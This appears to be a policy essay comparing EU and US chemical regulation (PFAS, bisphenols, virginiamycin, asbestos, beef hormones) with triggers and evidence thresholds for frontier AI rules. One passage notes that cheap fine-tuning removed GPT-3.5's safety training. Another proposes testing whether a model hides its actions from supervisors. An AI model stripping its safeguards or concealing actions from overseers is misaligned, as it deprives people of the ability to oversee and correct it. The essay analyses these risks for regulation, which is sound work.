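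But tonnage doesn't measure how toxic a substance is. A company can sell 900 kilograms a year of a highly toxic substance without registering it, while another has to register 1,100 kilograms of something almost harmless. The threshold also applies to each manufacturer or importer separately. If three importers each bring in 900 kilograms of the same substance in a year, 2.7 tonnes enter the EU and none of the importers has to register it.

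Polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, are exempt from registration at any tonnage. The usual justification is that most are too large to enter living cells. Companies must still register many of the smaller molecules used to make them, and the authorities can still restrict a polymer. But without registration dossiers, the authorities have less information for deciding which polymers to restrict. Exempting a whole class because an assumption holds for most of its members can therefore make the exceptions harder to find.

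### What somebody has measured

Whether a substance goes on the REACH authorisation list depends mainly on its properties. ECHA can propose a substance that causes cancer, damages reproduction, or persists and builds up in living things. The law sets numerical thresholds for some of these properties. For example, a substance normally counts as bioaccumulative if its concentration in a fish or other aquatic animal is more than 2,000 times that in the surrounding water.

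This kind of trigger is closest to what legislators care about, but it works only if somebody has done the right test. PFOA, which manufacturers used to make non-stick coatings, is one of the best-known pollutants in Europe. It falls far below the bioaccumulation limit in fish, which can get rid of it through their gills. Mammals cannot, so it stays in human blood for years. ECHA's member state committee recognised PFOA as bioaccumulative in 2013, but it had to rely on evidence from people and wildlife, because PFOA would have passed under the fish limit alone.

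### Which family it belongs to

Companies can also avoid a rule by replacing the listed substance with a close relative. Bisphenol A was common in the coating of till receipts until January 2020, when the EU began limiting it because of its effects on reproduction. Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, whose molecule differs only in the group that joins its two rings. In 2023 ECHA put bisphenol S on its list of substances of very high concern because it damages reproduction and disrupts hormones. The switch was legal, and the companies may have believed that bisphenol S was safer, but a rule that covered only bisphenol A gave them little reason to check.

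PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals that includes PFOA, present the same problem on a much larger scale. They break down extremely slowly because their carbon–fluorine bonds are so strong. As regulators restricted the long-chain members, manufacturers moved to shorter chains and other variants. The EU has also tried covering one subgroup at a time. A 2026 regulation added acids with chains of 9 to 21 carbon atoms to the EU's list of persistent pollutants, according to *les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants* (2026) by the French campaign group Générations Futures. But about 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS* (2026). The auditors found that the EU was among the first to act against harmful PFAS but that many remain unregulated.

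In January 2023 the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed restricting PFAS as a group under REACH. The proposal covers all uses of all non-degradable PFAS, according to *ECHA’s update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026). It includes fluorinated polymers, even though they are exempt from registration. The authorities can make one case for thousands of substances. Their main argument is that PFAS, or the substances they turn into, persist in the environment for a very long time, so the authorities do not have to wait for a full set of toxicity studies on each one. A manufacturer also cannot avoid the restriction by switching to another substance in the group.

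The restriction will catch some uses that do little harm or have no good substitute. The consultation drew more than 5,600 comments. The five countries had already assessed 14 sectors in detail and added eight more in an updated proposal in June 2025. ECHA's risk committee adopted its opinion on 2 March 2026, and Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* reports that it supported a group-wide restriction. The committee also wanted conditions on any exemptions, including site-specific management plans, consumer labels and emissions reports, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*.

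The agency's socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The restriction is not yet law, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the new legislation is planned for early 2027. Restricting the whole PFAS family at once has been slow, but thousands of separate restrictions would surely have taken far longer.

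### Compute and capability

Legislators face a similar choice with frontier models. Most of their rules start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. Compute is a process trigger because it depends on how the developer made the model. Like tonnage, it is also practical because a developer can estimate it before training begins and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

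In one respect, training compute is a weaker measure than tonnage, which roughly tracks exposure. A model's training compute is the same whether ten people use the model or a billion. Legislators use compute as a sign of capability because they assume that models with more training can do more. A capability trigger would apply directly to what they fear, such as a model that can substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. But like any trigger based on a product's properties, it depends on somebody running a suitable test.

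A compute threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched with 10²⁵ about 27 months later. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. As companies' budgets grow, they train more models above the threshold, some of which may pose no unusual dangers. A fixed threshold can therefore produce more false negatives and more false positives over time.

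Unlike a compute threshold, a capability trigger can cover a dangerous model however little compute was used to train it, but someone has to test the model first. If only developers above the compute threshold must run tests, an equally capable model trained with less compute may reach the public untested, much as a substance sold in quantities below one tonne a year can escape registration. If a developer's duties instead begin when it discovers a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look for one, as a chemical company does when it may sell a substance until someone shows that it is harmful.

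Distillation is a second way around a compute threshold. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", and the student gains some of the teacher's abilities for a fraction of the compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six such students of its R1 model, built on smaller open models from other companies. Like bisphenol S, which replaced bisphenol A, a distilled model does much the same job as the original but falls outside the definition. New York's legislators anticipated this problem, and their original version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. A developer could still avoid the rules by staying below that second threshold.

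A capability test can identify a dangerous student model, but only if somebody runs it. Treating every student model as dangerous would go too far, because student models often lose abilities that their training data did not cover. For example, a model distilled to summarise legal documents may be no use to someone planning an attack.

Fine-tuned copies are even harder for rules to cover. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small amount of data. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's responsibilities for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares thousands of small companies from duties meant for frontier developers. But removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. In 2023, researchers at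 Princeton and elsewhere undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Fine-tuning can also defeat a capability trigger, since a test of the original model may not describe the retrained copy. The regulation on new genomic techniques has a useful rule for this. Conventionally bred offspring of a category 1 plant keep that status without another check, but if breeders edit the plant again, the new plant must go through verification. Under a similar rule for AI, an unchanged copy of a model would keep the original's status, while further training would require a new assessment.

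Enforcers would face the same problem as they do with edited plants. An investigator can often recognise a fine-tuned copy of a model by comparing its weights with the original's, but a distilled model has its own weights, and there may be no reliable way to prove which model it was distilled from.

Legislators could also apply the rules based on company size, as the FRONTIER Act does in part. This covers a large developer's smaller and distilled models as well as its biggest ones, and company size is easy to check from accounts. But it misses a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's powerful model.

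### A combined trigger and its costs

The environmental record supports using compute as a first screen, with a capability test that can override it and a rule for derivatives. The edited-plant regulation combines numerical limits with excluded traits and a rule for offspring, and REACH adds property-based controls to its tonnage bands. The AI Act partly follows this approach. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not present systemic risk. Of the three elements, the Act handles derivatives least well.

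Someone would have to keep the compute threshold up to date. The European Commission may amend the limits for edited plants, but it must first publish a report, including a review of the scientific literature, showing that the limits no longer reflect what occurs in nature or conventional breeding. A similar duty for AI would make it harder to move the threshold for political reasons. It would also take time, and a two-year review would be too slow for a threshold that loses much of its meaning in that period. A fixed schedule, perhaps a review every six months, seems safer than letting the authority decide when to start one.

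The capability override would require a public body to test some models below the threshold, including models whose developers have filed nothing. The body would need staff, computing power and access to non-public models. It could not test every model, so it would have to choose which ones to test based on other signs, such as strong results on public benchmarks or a known link to a powerful model.

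Covering derivatives would probably be the most expensive part of the rules. A family rule as broad as the PFAS proposal would cover every model descended from a frontier model, including university experiments and customer-service chatbots, and the authority would receive a very large number of exemption requests. For many fine-tuned models, a serious test for dangerous capabilities would cost more than the fine-tuning did. A narrower rule would cover only derivatives of models that have already shown a dangerous capability, and only when someone has trained them further. It could also require the original developer to test, before publishing the weights, what the model could do if others fine-tuned it to remove the safeguards. That would put most of the cost on a few large companies. It would not help with a rival who distils the model without permission, and the resulting model would come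 under the rules only if the authority found and tested it.

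## How much evidence of danger permits action

Even when a law covers a product, an authority needs sufficient evidence before restricting it. EU judges have required more than conjecture but much less than proof. World trade rules normally require governments to base restrictions on an assessment of the specific risk. In 1991, a US court accepted that asbestos was toxic but overturned a ban on it, partly because the regulator had not shown that milder rules would fail.

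### Antibiotics in animal feed

For many years, farmers mixed low doses of antibiotics into feed to make animals grow faster. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. It belongs to the streptogramins, a family that also includes medicines for people. Since the 1970s, scientists had warned that bacteria in farm animals could become resistant to such drugs and pass the resistance to people, making the medicines ineffective. When the EU acted in 1998, nobody had proved that this was happening.

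*The Precautionary Principle: New Developments in the Case Law of the Court of First Instance* (Segnana, 2002) describes the scientific dispute over virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed. Denmark banned this use mainly because of a report by the Danish Veterinary Laboratory. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet treat infections with streptogramins, but warned that this could change. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought that the Danish data did not justify a ban, and that a full risk assessment was impossible without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied that it contained nothing new. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which consists of national ministers, still banned virginiamycin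 and three other antibiotics from feed.

Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, to annul the ban, and lost in September 2002. The judges held that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or serious, but could not base a ban on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". According to the court's press release (*Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, Times Higher Education, 2002), a risk implies some probability of harm, and authorities may not aim for zero risk. The court did not say how probable the harm must be.

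The ban on virginiamycin passed this test because the Council could cite three scientific studies of the suspected link, and because resistance is almost impossible to reverse once it has spread. The ministers could depart from the committee's advice only if they gave reasons at the same scientific level. The judges were more lenient about procedure. They found that the committee's brief reply on the rat experiment was not a scientific opinion, but excused the lack of one because the institutions already knew enough to take the study into account.

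In practice, the court asked whether scientists had found support for the suspected mechanism, and it did not require an estimate of how likely the harm was. This seems a sensible threshold for irreversible harm. The committee had good scientific reasons to want figures, but resistance could have spread while researchers collected them. A mistaken ban would also have done limited harm. When the Court of First Instance (1999) refused to suspend the ban during the case, its president noted that Pfizer could still sell virginiamycin outside the EU and that the authorities had to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000.

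In November 2002, however, the same court annulled precautionary decisions by the European Commission to withdraw several appetite suppressants from the market. In that case, Artegodan, the Court of First Instance objected, among other things, that the Commission had relied on the same data as in 1996, when it had let the drugs stay on sale, and that views of what risk was acceptable had not changed. An authority that has approved a product therefore needs a new reason to withdraw it.

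### A pesticide with a favourable assessment

Eight years later, EU judges accepted weaker grounds for action. Under EU pesticide law, Gowan had to show that its fungicide fenarimol was acceptably safe. The United Kingdom assessed fenarimol on the EU's behalf and favoured approval. The Commission then asked for an extra study of possible hormonal effects over the full life cycle of fish. The British assessors found the risk acceptable, and an EU expert group agreed. In October 2004 the Commission recommended approval for ten years.

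Several member states remained worried about hormonal effects, and the Commission gradually retreated. It approved fenarimol for only 18 months and only a few uses, such as tomatoes and greenhouse cucumbers. Gowan lost its main markets, including vines and apples, and argued that the restrictions amounted to a ban.

In *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the restrictions on fenarimol. It found that the concerns about the chemical were not "purely hypothetical". Some member states had put forward scientific evidence, and the Commission cited studies of hormone disruption by "certain substances". The OECD was also still developing guidelines for testing such effects. The court would have struck down the restrictions only if they were manifestly inappropriate.

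The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* criticizes the court for accepting the Commission's reliance on precaution without checking whether the Commission had done its analysis properly. That criticism is largely right. Unfinished test guidelines show that scientists want better methods, as they do in most fields, but they are not evidence that fenarimol is dangerous. Some evidence did concern fenarimol itself, since an EU scientific committee had considered reduced fertility in male rats relevant to people. But the judgment does not explain how that finding outweighed the favourable assessment. If a court applies the ban on conjecture this loosely, an authority can usually satisfy it by showing that experts are still working on the subject.

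### Hormones in beef

Trade judges were stricter about similar evidence. The EU banned imports of meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires governments to base protective measures on a risk assessment. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU. It declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of international law, but held that the principle could not override the duty to assess the risk.

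The Appellate Body did not set a high bar for what an assessment must find. A government may choose a stricter level of protection than the international standard. It doesn't have to show that a risk exceeds some minimum size, and it may rely on a respected minority of scientists. It may also count risks from farmers misusing a hormone, because people are exposed to what happens on farms and not just in laboratories. But it cannot rely on the theoretical uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove a substance completely safe.

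The EU lost because its evidence was too general. It had studies showing that the hormones could cause cancer, but they didn't examine the residues left in meat from treated cattle. The studies of those residues mostly found them safe if farmers followed good practice. One expert, George Lucier, estimated that among a million women, one would develop breast cancer from eating such meat. The Appellate Body calculated in a footnote that this could mean up to 371 cases of cancer across the EU, but gave the estimate little weight because it didn't come from research on residues. The EU also argued that misuse of the hormones was a danger, but it had never properly assessed that risk.

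There was almost no evidence on the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate. The United States and Canada declined to submit the assessments they knew of because the material was confidential, and the EU still lost for lack of a risk assessment. This result is troubling for any field in which companies hold most of the data, because when a rule requires specific evidence, a company can benefit from keeping that evidence secret unless the authority can demand the data or act provisionally without them.

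Article 5.7 of the WTO agreement lets a government provisionally restrict a product when the scientific evidence is insufficient, using whatever relevant information it has. The government must then seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The EU chose not to invoke this article for its ban on hormone-treated beef. After losing the WTO case, it kept the ban despite retaliatory tariffs. In 2003 it made the ban on one hormone permanent and relabelled the bans on the other five as provisional.

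Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement applies when evidence is lacking, not when scientists disagree about plentiful evidence. In 2003 the Appellate Body rejected Japan's attempt to use it to justify restrictions on American apples, because scientists had already studied the plant disease in question extensively. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* lists the relationship between insufficient evidence and scientific uncertainty among the issues still to be resolved. The agreement would not apply to AI models, but the approach in Article 5.7 would suit them well because it lets an authority act on limited evidence while requiring it to seek better evidence.

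### Asbestos and the American chemicals act

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk". It then had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. If a company sued, the EPA needed substantial evidence for its rule, a more demanding standard than American courts usually apply to regulations.

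The EPA also found it hard to get the evidence. Liebler writes in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2014) that the act required the agency to have evidence of potential risk or extensive exposure before it could order the tests that would show whether a risk existed. In 32 years the agency required testing for only about 200 of the more than 82,000 chemicals that companies had brought into commerce. Liebler wanted to reverse the burden of proof, but critics of that remedy could still agree that the act had this problem.

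Asbestos should have been the easy case to regulate. The EPA started work in 1979, and its expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies. The agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save between 148 and 202 lives and cost $450–800 million, which is very roughly $2–5 million per life.

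Manufacturers and others challenged the ban, and in the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected it. The judges had these main objections:

- The EPA had compared a ban with no further action under the act. It had not calculated the costs and benefits of anything in between, such as warning labels or stricter workplace controls. The court wanted it to start with the mildest option and work upwards.
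- It had counted only the lives saved over 13 years and treated later ones as an unquantified bonus. For asbestos pipe, it expected to save about three lives at a cost of $43–76 million each, and argued that later lives made up the difference.
- It had refused to consider the dangers of substitutes, although some were known to cause cancer.
- It had revealed an important method for estimating exposure only after the public hearings had closed.

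Some of these objections were fair. Without looking at the substitutes, the EPA couldn't be sure that the ban would make workers safer. The 13-year limit also weakened its case, because a twenty-year-old worker would remain at risk for more than thirty years after it ended. But the demand to evaluate every milder option made a ban extremely hard to defend. The EPA lost because it had too little evidence about the remedies, even though it had strong evidence that asbestos was dangerous. According to Rothschild (2024), people long considered the act a dead letter after this defeat.

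In 2016, Congress amended the act to remove the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, which matter only when it chooses a remedy. It must evaluate existing chemicals by set deadlines, and it can order tests more easily. It must also reach a finding on a new chemical before the manufacturer may sell it. To restrict a chemical already on sale, though, the EPA still has to establish the risk and defend its rule with substantial evidence.

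Asbestos was among the first ten chemicals that the EPA evaluated under the new rules. In 2022 the agency proposed a ban on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2022) supported the ban but wanted it to take effect in chlorine production after 180 days, instead of the more than two years that the EPA had proposed. The final rule came in March 2024, 45 years after the EPA had started work, and gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to convert. Industry groups challenged the new ban in the Fifth Circuit, the court that had rejected the old one. In July 2025 the EPA abandoned a plan to reconsider the new ban.

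The 2024 ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings. The EPA originally left such older uses out of its evaluations, but a court ruled in 2019 that it should not have (EPA 2021). In November 2024 the agency found that these uses also pose an unreasonable risk, so it must write further rules.

### Three thresholds for AI

A law on frontier models could let an authority act on a plausible mechanism, a measured dangerous capability or imminent harm.

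A plausible mechanism is a credible account of how a model could cause serious harm, without a measurement showing that it can. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states should act on similar grounds. They write that experts generally agree the risk of human extinction from AI is above zero, and that this obliges states to regulate AI even though nobody knows the probability. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

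The WTO's judges would not accept a risk above zero as enough by itself, and would probably call it theoretical uncertainty. The survey is better evidence, but like Lucier's estimate, it is expert opinion about a general danger. It may well justify passing a law, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is more dangerous than its rivals, which an authority would need to know before singling it out.

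Researchers can strengthen the evidence for a plausible mechanism before any disaster by testing some of its steps. For example, they could place a model in a simulated company and see whether it hides its actions from its supervisors. Like the experiment on live rats, this would show that one step can happen, but not how often it happens elsewhere. Such evidence would probably satisfy the court that decided Pfizer's case, especially if the feared harm were irreversible.

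A rule could permit action only when a test shows that the model itself has a dangerous capability. Evaluators might give one group of amateurs the model and another group only the internet, and compare how well they plan the production of a biological weapon. Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and the plans from the group with the model scored about two and a half times as high. Even with this result, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards only because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous capability. A regulator that had to prove the capability could not have ordered the same safeguards on that evidence.

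Imminent harm is the most demanding threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require it for an emergency order, and Anthropic's leaked draft would require it before a court could stop a model. An authority could sometimes meet it before a first disaster, for example if police found a group using a model to prepare an attack, or if a developer reported that criminals had stolen a model's weights. But evidence like this depends on somebody watching the right users at the right time. If the danger comes from an ability that nobody knew the model had, there may be no evidence of it until the disaster happens.

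The older cases suggest that an imminence test would miss a lot. Virginiamycin would have stayed in animal feed, because even the Danish laboratory saw no acute threat. Asbestos would also have been hard to stop at the start, because the diseases it causes appear decades after exposure. An imminence test makes sense for emergency powers, when officials want to act before the company has had a hearing. As the only ground for stopping a model, it would miss many dangerous ones.

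More drastic measures should require stronger evidence. A plausible mechanism for harm should be enough to order tests or demand internal records. A higher threshold would repeat the problem in the American chemicals act, under which the regulator needed evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide it. A test result that indicates danger, or a serious test that could not rule it out, could justify safeguards or a short delay to release. The authority could reserve immediate suspension for imminent harm. Restricting the publication of a model's weights should require less evidence than restricting access through a company's own servers, because the company can withdraw the service later. How to weigh a catastrophe of unknown probability is a separate problem for decision theory.

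If a plausible mechanism for harm were enough to stop a model, officials could abuse that power. Suppose a chatbot gives answers that the governing party dislikes shortly before an election. Officials write a memo explaining how a persuasive model could cause mass unrest, and suspend the chatbot but not its equally persuasive competitors. The company submits tests showing no unusual ability to persuade, and the officials reply that tests cannot exclude unknown dangers. No test result could answer that objection, so the suspension could last indefinitely.

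The conditions from Pfizer's case would help here, because the officials would need an independent scientific assessment and could reject it only by giving reasons of the same scientific standard. They would also have to explain why they had treated similar models differently, as the European Commission's guidelines on precaution require. A fixed expiry date would force them to produce new evidence or let the model return. These conditions would work only if judges enforced them, and a court as deferential as the one in Gowan's case might accept the memo.

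## How to decide when probabilities are unknown

An authority with enough evidence to act still has to choose whether to allow, delay or ban a product, often without knowing how likely the harm is. Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing without probabilities, but these work best when caution means giving up little. It is often more useful to ask, as economists suggest, what the authority would learn by waiting. Pesticide and food regulators mostly rely on fixed cut-offs and safety margins instead of estimating probabilities.

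### A principle that forbids every option

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that a strong precautionary principle gives regulators no guidance. Such a principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates risks too, so the principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", as the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of Sunstein's argument, puts it. One of his examples is arsenic in drinking water. A lax limit exposes people to a poison that causes cancer. A very strict limit makes tap water more expensive, and some households might switch to private wells that contain even more arsenic. The principle therefore rules out both limits and everything in between.

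Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they look at one risk at a time. They dislike losses more than they like equivalent gains, so the damage a new product might do seems worse than missing out on its benefits. They also tend to think nature is safe and new technology is dangerous. He accepts the weaker principle that regulators need not wait for certainty.

Defenders of precaution reply that he has chosen an implausibly broad version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that in past cases the risks of regulating and of not regulating were rarely equal. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends even the strong version, which reverses the burden of proof, because it pushes companies to research risks. A reversed burden doesn't paralyse the regulator, since it settles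 what happens when there is doubt, but people may still suffer from not having the product.

Limiting the precautionary principle to severe dangers only partly resolves its contradiction. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel defends precaution but concedes that the contradiction remains whenever the precaution could itself do severe harm.

### The best worst case

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's example of a choice between two gambles. The first ends with either $100 or being shot, and the second with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would be wise to take the second. That choice follows the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

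As a general rule, maximin is far too timid. Sunstein imagines a technology that, compared with a ban, would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin would ban it. In 2006 Gardiner therefore proposed using the rule only under four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
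- The other options have outcomes that the decision-makers cannot accept.
- The threats are realistic. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the principle seems to agree on this condition.

Both Steel and Sunstein think this makes the rule nearly trivial, because hardly anyone would refuse protection against a catastrophe if they gave up almost nothing to get it. Gardiner believed that climate change and genetically modified crops met his conditions. Sunstein replies that avoiding the worst climate outcomes at any price would make energy much more expensive and increase poverty, so the second condition fails. He adds that the crops example now looks badly out of date. That example is a useful warning for AI regulators, because people who judge a technology early can misjudge both its threat and the benefits they would give up.

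Gardiner's rule also doesn't help when every option could end badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. The authorities can allow a treatment with iron acetate or ban it. Some scientists think the treatment would save the lake, some think the lake will recover by itself, and others think it will die either way. The treatment would also harm land animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

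| Decision | If the treatment works | If the lake recovers by itself | If the lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the treatment | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Ban the treatment | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours the ban, whose worst outcome is −12 rather than −17. Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best one the authorities could have achieved with hindsight. The shortfall could reach 7 if they banned the treatment but only 5 if they allowed it, so this rule favours allowing it. Each rule has defenders who consider it the proper form of precaution. Gardiner's restricted rule does not apply, because the lake may die under either option, so neither guarantees an acceptable minimum.

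### Precautions that pass their own test

Steel treats the precautionary principle as a template in which the regulator fills in how much evidence is enough, what kind of harm counts and which precaution follows. The precaution must then be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also recommend against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

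Steel's approach gives an answer for the lake, but the answer depends on which harms the regulator chose to count. If the rule requires action whenever there is scientific evidence that a lake may die, it recommends the treatment. It doesn't also recommend against the treatment, because no scientist thinks the treatment would kill the lake. But if the rule covered any serious harm to wildlife, it would recommend against the treatment because of the risk to land animals.

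Steel applies the same reasoning to climate change. He argues that a carbon tax is consistent because it would reduce world output by an estimated 1–3.5% by 2050, which is not a catastrophe, whereas warming could severely harm many millions of people. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that he never explains what makes something a catastrophe or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This is a serious gap, because consistency depends on what the regulator counts as a catastrophe.

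Steel's test is less helpful when both options could be catastrophic. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, discusses solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Deploying it might cause an unforeseen disaster, while banning it might leave the world without protection against extreme warming. Steel's test would favour cutting emissions if that could still prevent the warming. If it were too late for that, a rule against every plausible catastrophe would forbid both deployment and a ban. The regulator could raise the threshold of evidence until only one of the dangers met it, but the choice of threshold would then determine the decision.

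Stefánsson points out that a regulator may be able to compare likelihoods without putting numbers on them. It might conclude, for instance, that geoengineering reduces the chance of a climate disaster by more than it increases the chance of some other disaster. This seems the right approach in such a case, although the judgement may be weak.

Stefánsson also proves that it is difficult to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits. A regulator that ignores very small increases in risk may approve a long series of products, each slightly riskier and more useful than the last, and end up with one that it would have rejected in a direct comparison with the first. A regulator that instead ignores any risk below a fixed threshold, such as 1%, would approve ten unrelated products that each carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, even though together they carry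 a chance of almost 5%. To avoid this, the regulator would have to assess all products together, which he considers impossible in practice. These results depend on technical assumptions that a defender of precaution could reject, but a regulator who approves products one at a time should still keep track of the total risk.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions in which the outcomes are uncertain, the uncertainty may shrink with time and one option is irreversible. For example, a government that leaves a rainforest standing can still clear it later, but a government that clears it can't restore it if scientists discover a better use for it. Arrow and Fisher showed that the reversible option has extra value because it keeps the other option open. Economists call this option value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,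 option value supports precaution even if the decision-maker has no special aversion to risk.

Suppose that a new product is worth 100 to society if it is safe and costs society 1,000 if it is harmful, and that nobody can undo the harm. The authority can release the product now, ban it permanently or wait for a test. Waiting costs 10 of the benefit, and the test always reveals the truth. If the chance of harm is *p*, the average value of each option is:

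- Release now: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*
- Ban: 0
- Wait, then release only if the product is safe: 90(1 − *p*)

A ban is better than immediate release only if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Waiting is better than immediate release once *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%, because the expected harm it prevents, 1,000*p*, is then greater than the expected benefit it loses, 10(1 − *p*). At a 5% chance of harm, an authority that considered only release and a ban would release the product, even though waiting has almost twice the expected value.

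The best choice depends on how well the test detects harm. If it misses half of harmful products, waiting prevents only half of the expected harm, and the threshold for waiting rises to about 2%. Above about 15%, a ban is better than waiting for this weaker test, because even a product that passed would be too likely to be harmful to release. If the test provides no information, waiting before release is never better than releasing the product immediately. The table gives the average value of each option, assuming that an authority that waits will release the product unless the test finds harm.

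| Chance of harm | Release now | Ban | Wait for a perfect test | Wait for a test that misses half | Wait for a test that reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 0 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 79.1 |
| 5% | 45 | 0 | 85.5 | 60.5 | 35.5 |
| 20% | −120 | 0 | 72 | −28 | −128 |

This calculation can help even when nobody knows the probability. If experts can say only that the chance of harm is between 2% and 30%, waiting for a perfect test is the best option throughout that range. Sunstein calls knowing only the range "bounded uncertainty" and recommends breakeven analysis, which means checking whether an option is worthwhile at every point in the range. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits is worth adopting whatever the probabilities. But if the experts' range were 0.1% to 30%, breakeven analysis would not show whether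 to release the product or wait. Sunstein doubts that anyone can responsibly estimate the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years, though he thinks regulators rarely face complete uncertainty.

In the example, the threshold for waiting depends only on the loss from the delay, the size of the harm and the quality of the test, not on the product's total benefit. Purnhagen and Wesseler call a similar result the "bad news principle", since the case for delay depends on the losses it might avoid. They conclude that the known irreversible harms of several modified crops are far below the level that would justify waiting, and that immediate release is therefore compatible with precaution. They also count the benefits lost through delay, such as lower pesticide use. But their conclusion relies on evidence from decades of cultivation. When the first modified crops came to market in the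 1990s, regulators had less evidence and more to learn from waiting.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Greenhouse gases build up while governments wait for better climate models, and patients may die while a regulator studies a new drug. In such cases, option value favours acting sooner. The economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich, who worked on the theory of precaution in the early 2000s, add that a society that expects better information soon may sensibly take more risk today if it can still change course later. In the worked example, if the authority could withdraw a harmful product quickly and limit the loss to 100, waiting would be better than immediate release only if the probability of harm were above about 9%.

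### Cut-offs and safety factors

Many regulators decide without estimating probabilities. The EU's pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009, bars some active substances because of the harm they can cause. The authorities may not approve a known or presumed mutagen, a substance that can cause inheritable genetic damage. They must also refuse known or presumed carcinogens, and substances that damage reproduction or disrupt hormones, unless human exposure is negligible, for example because farmers use the product only in closed systems. Other cut-offs apply to the most persistent pollutants. For some of these substances, the authorities can make an exception for up to five years if farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to crops.

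These cut-offs apply to hazard, which is a substance's capacity to cause harm. Risk also depends on how much of the substance people encounter and how likely it is to harm them at that dose. A highly toxic chemical in a sealed tank is a serious hazard but may pose little risk.

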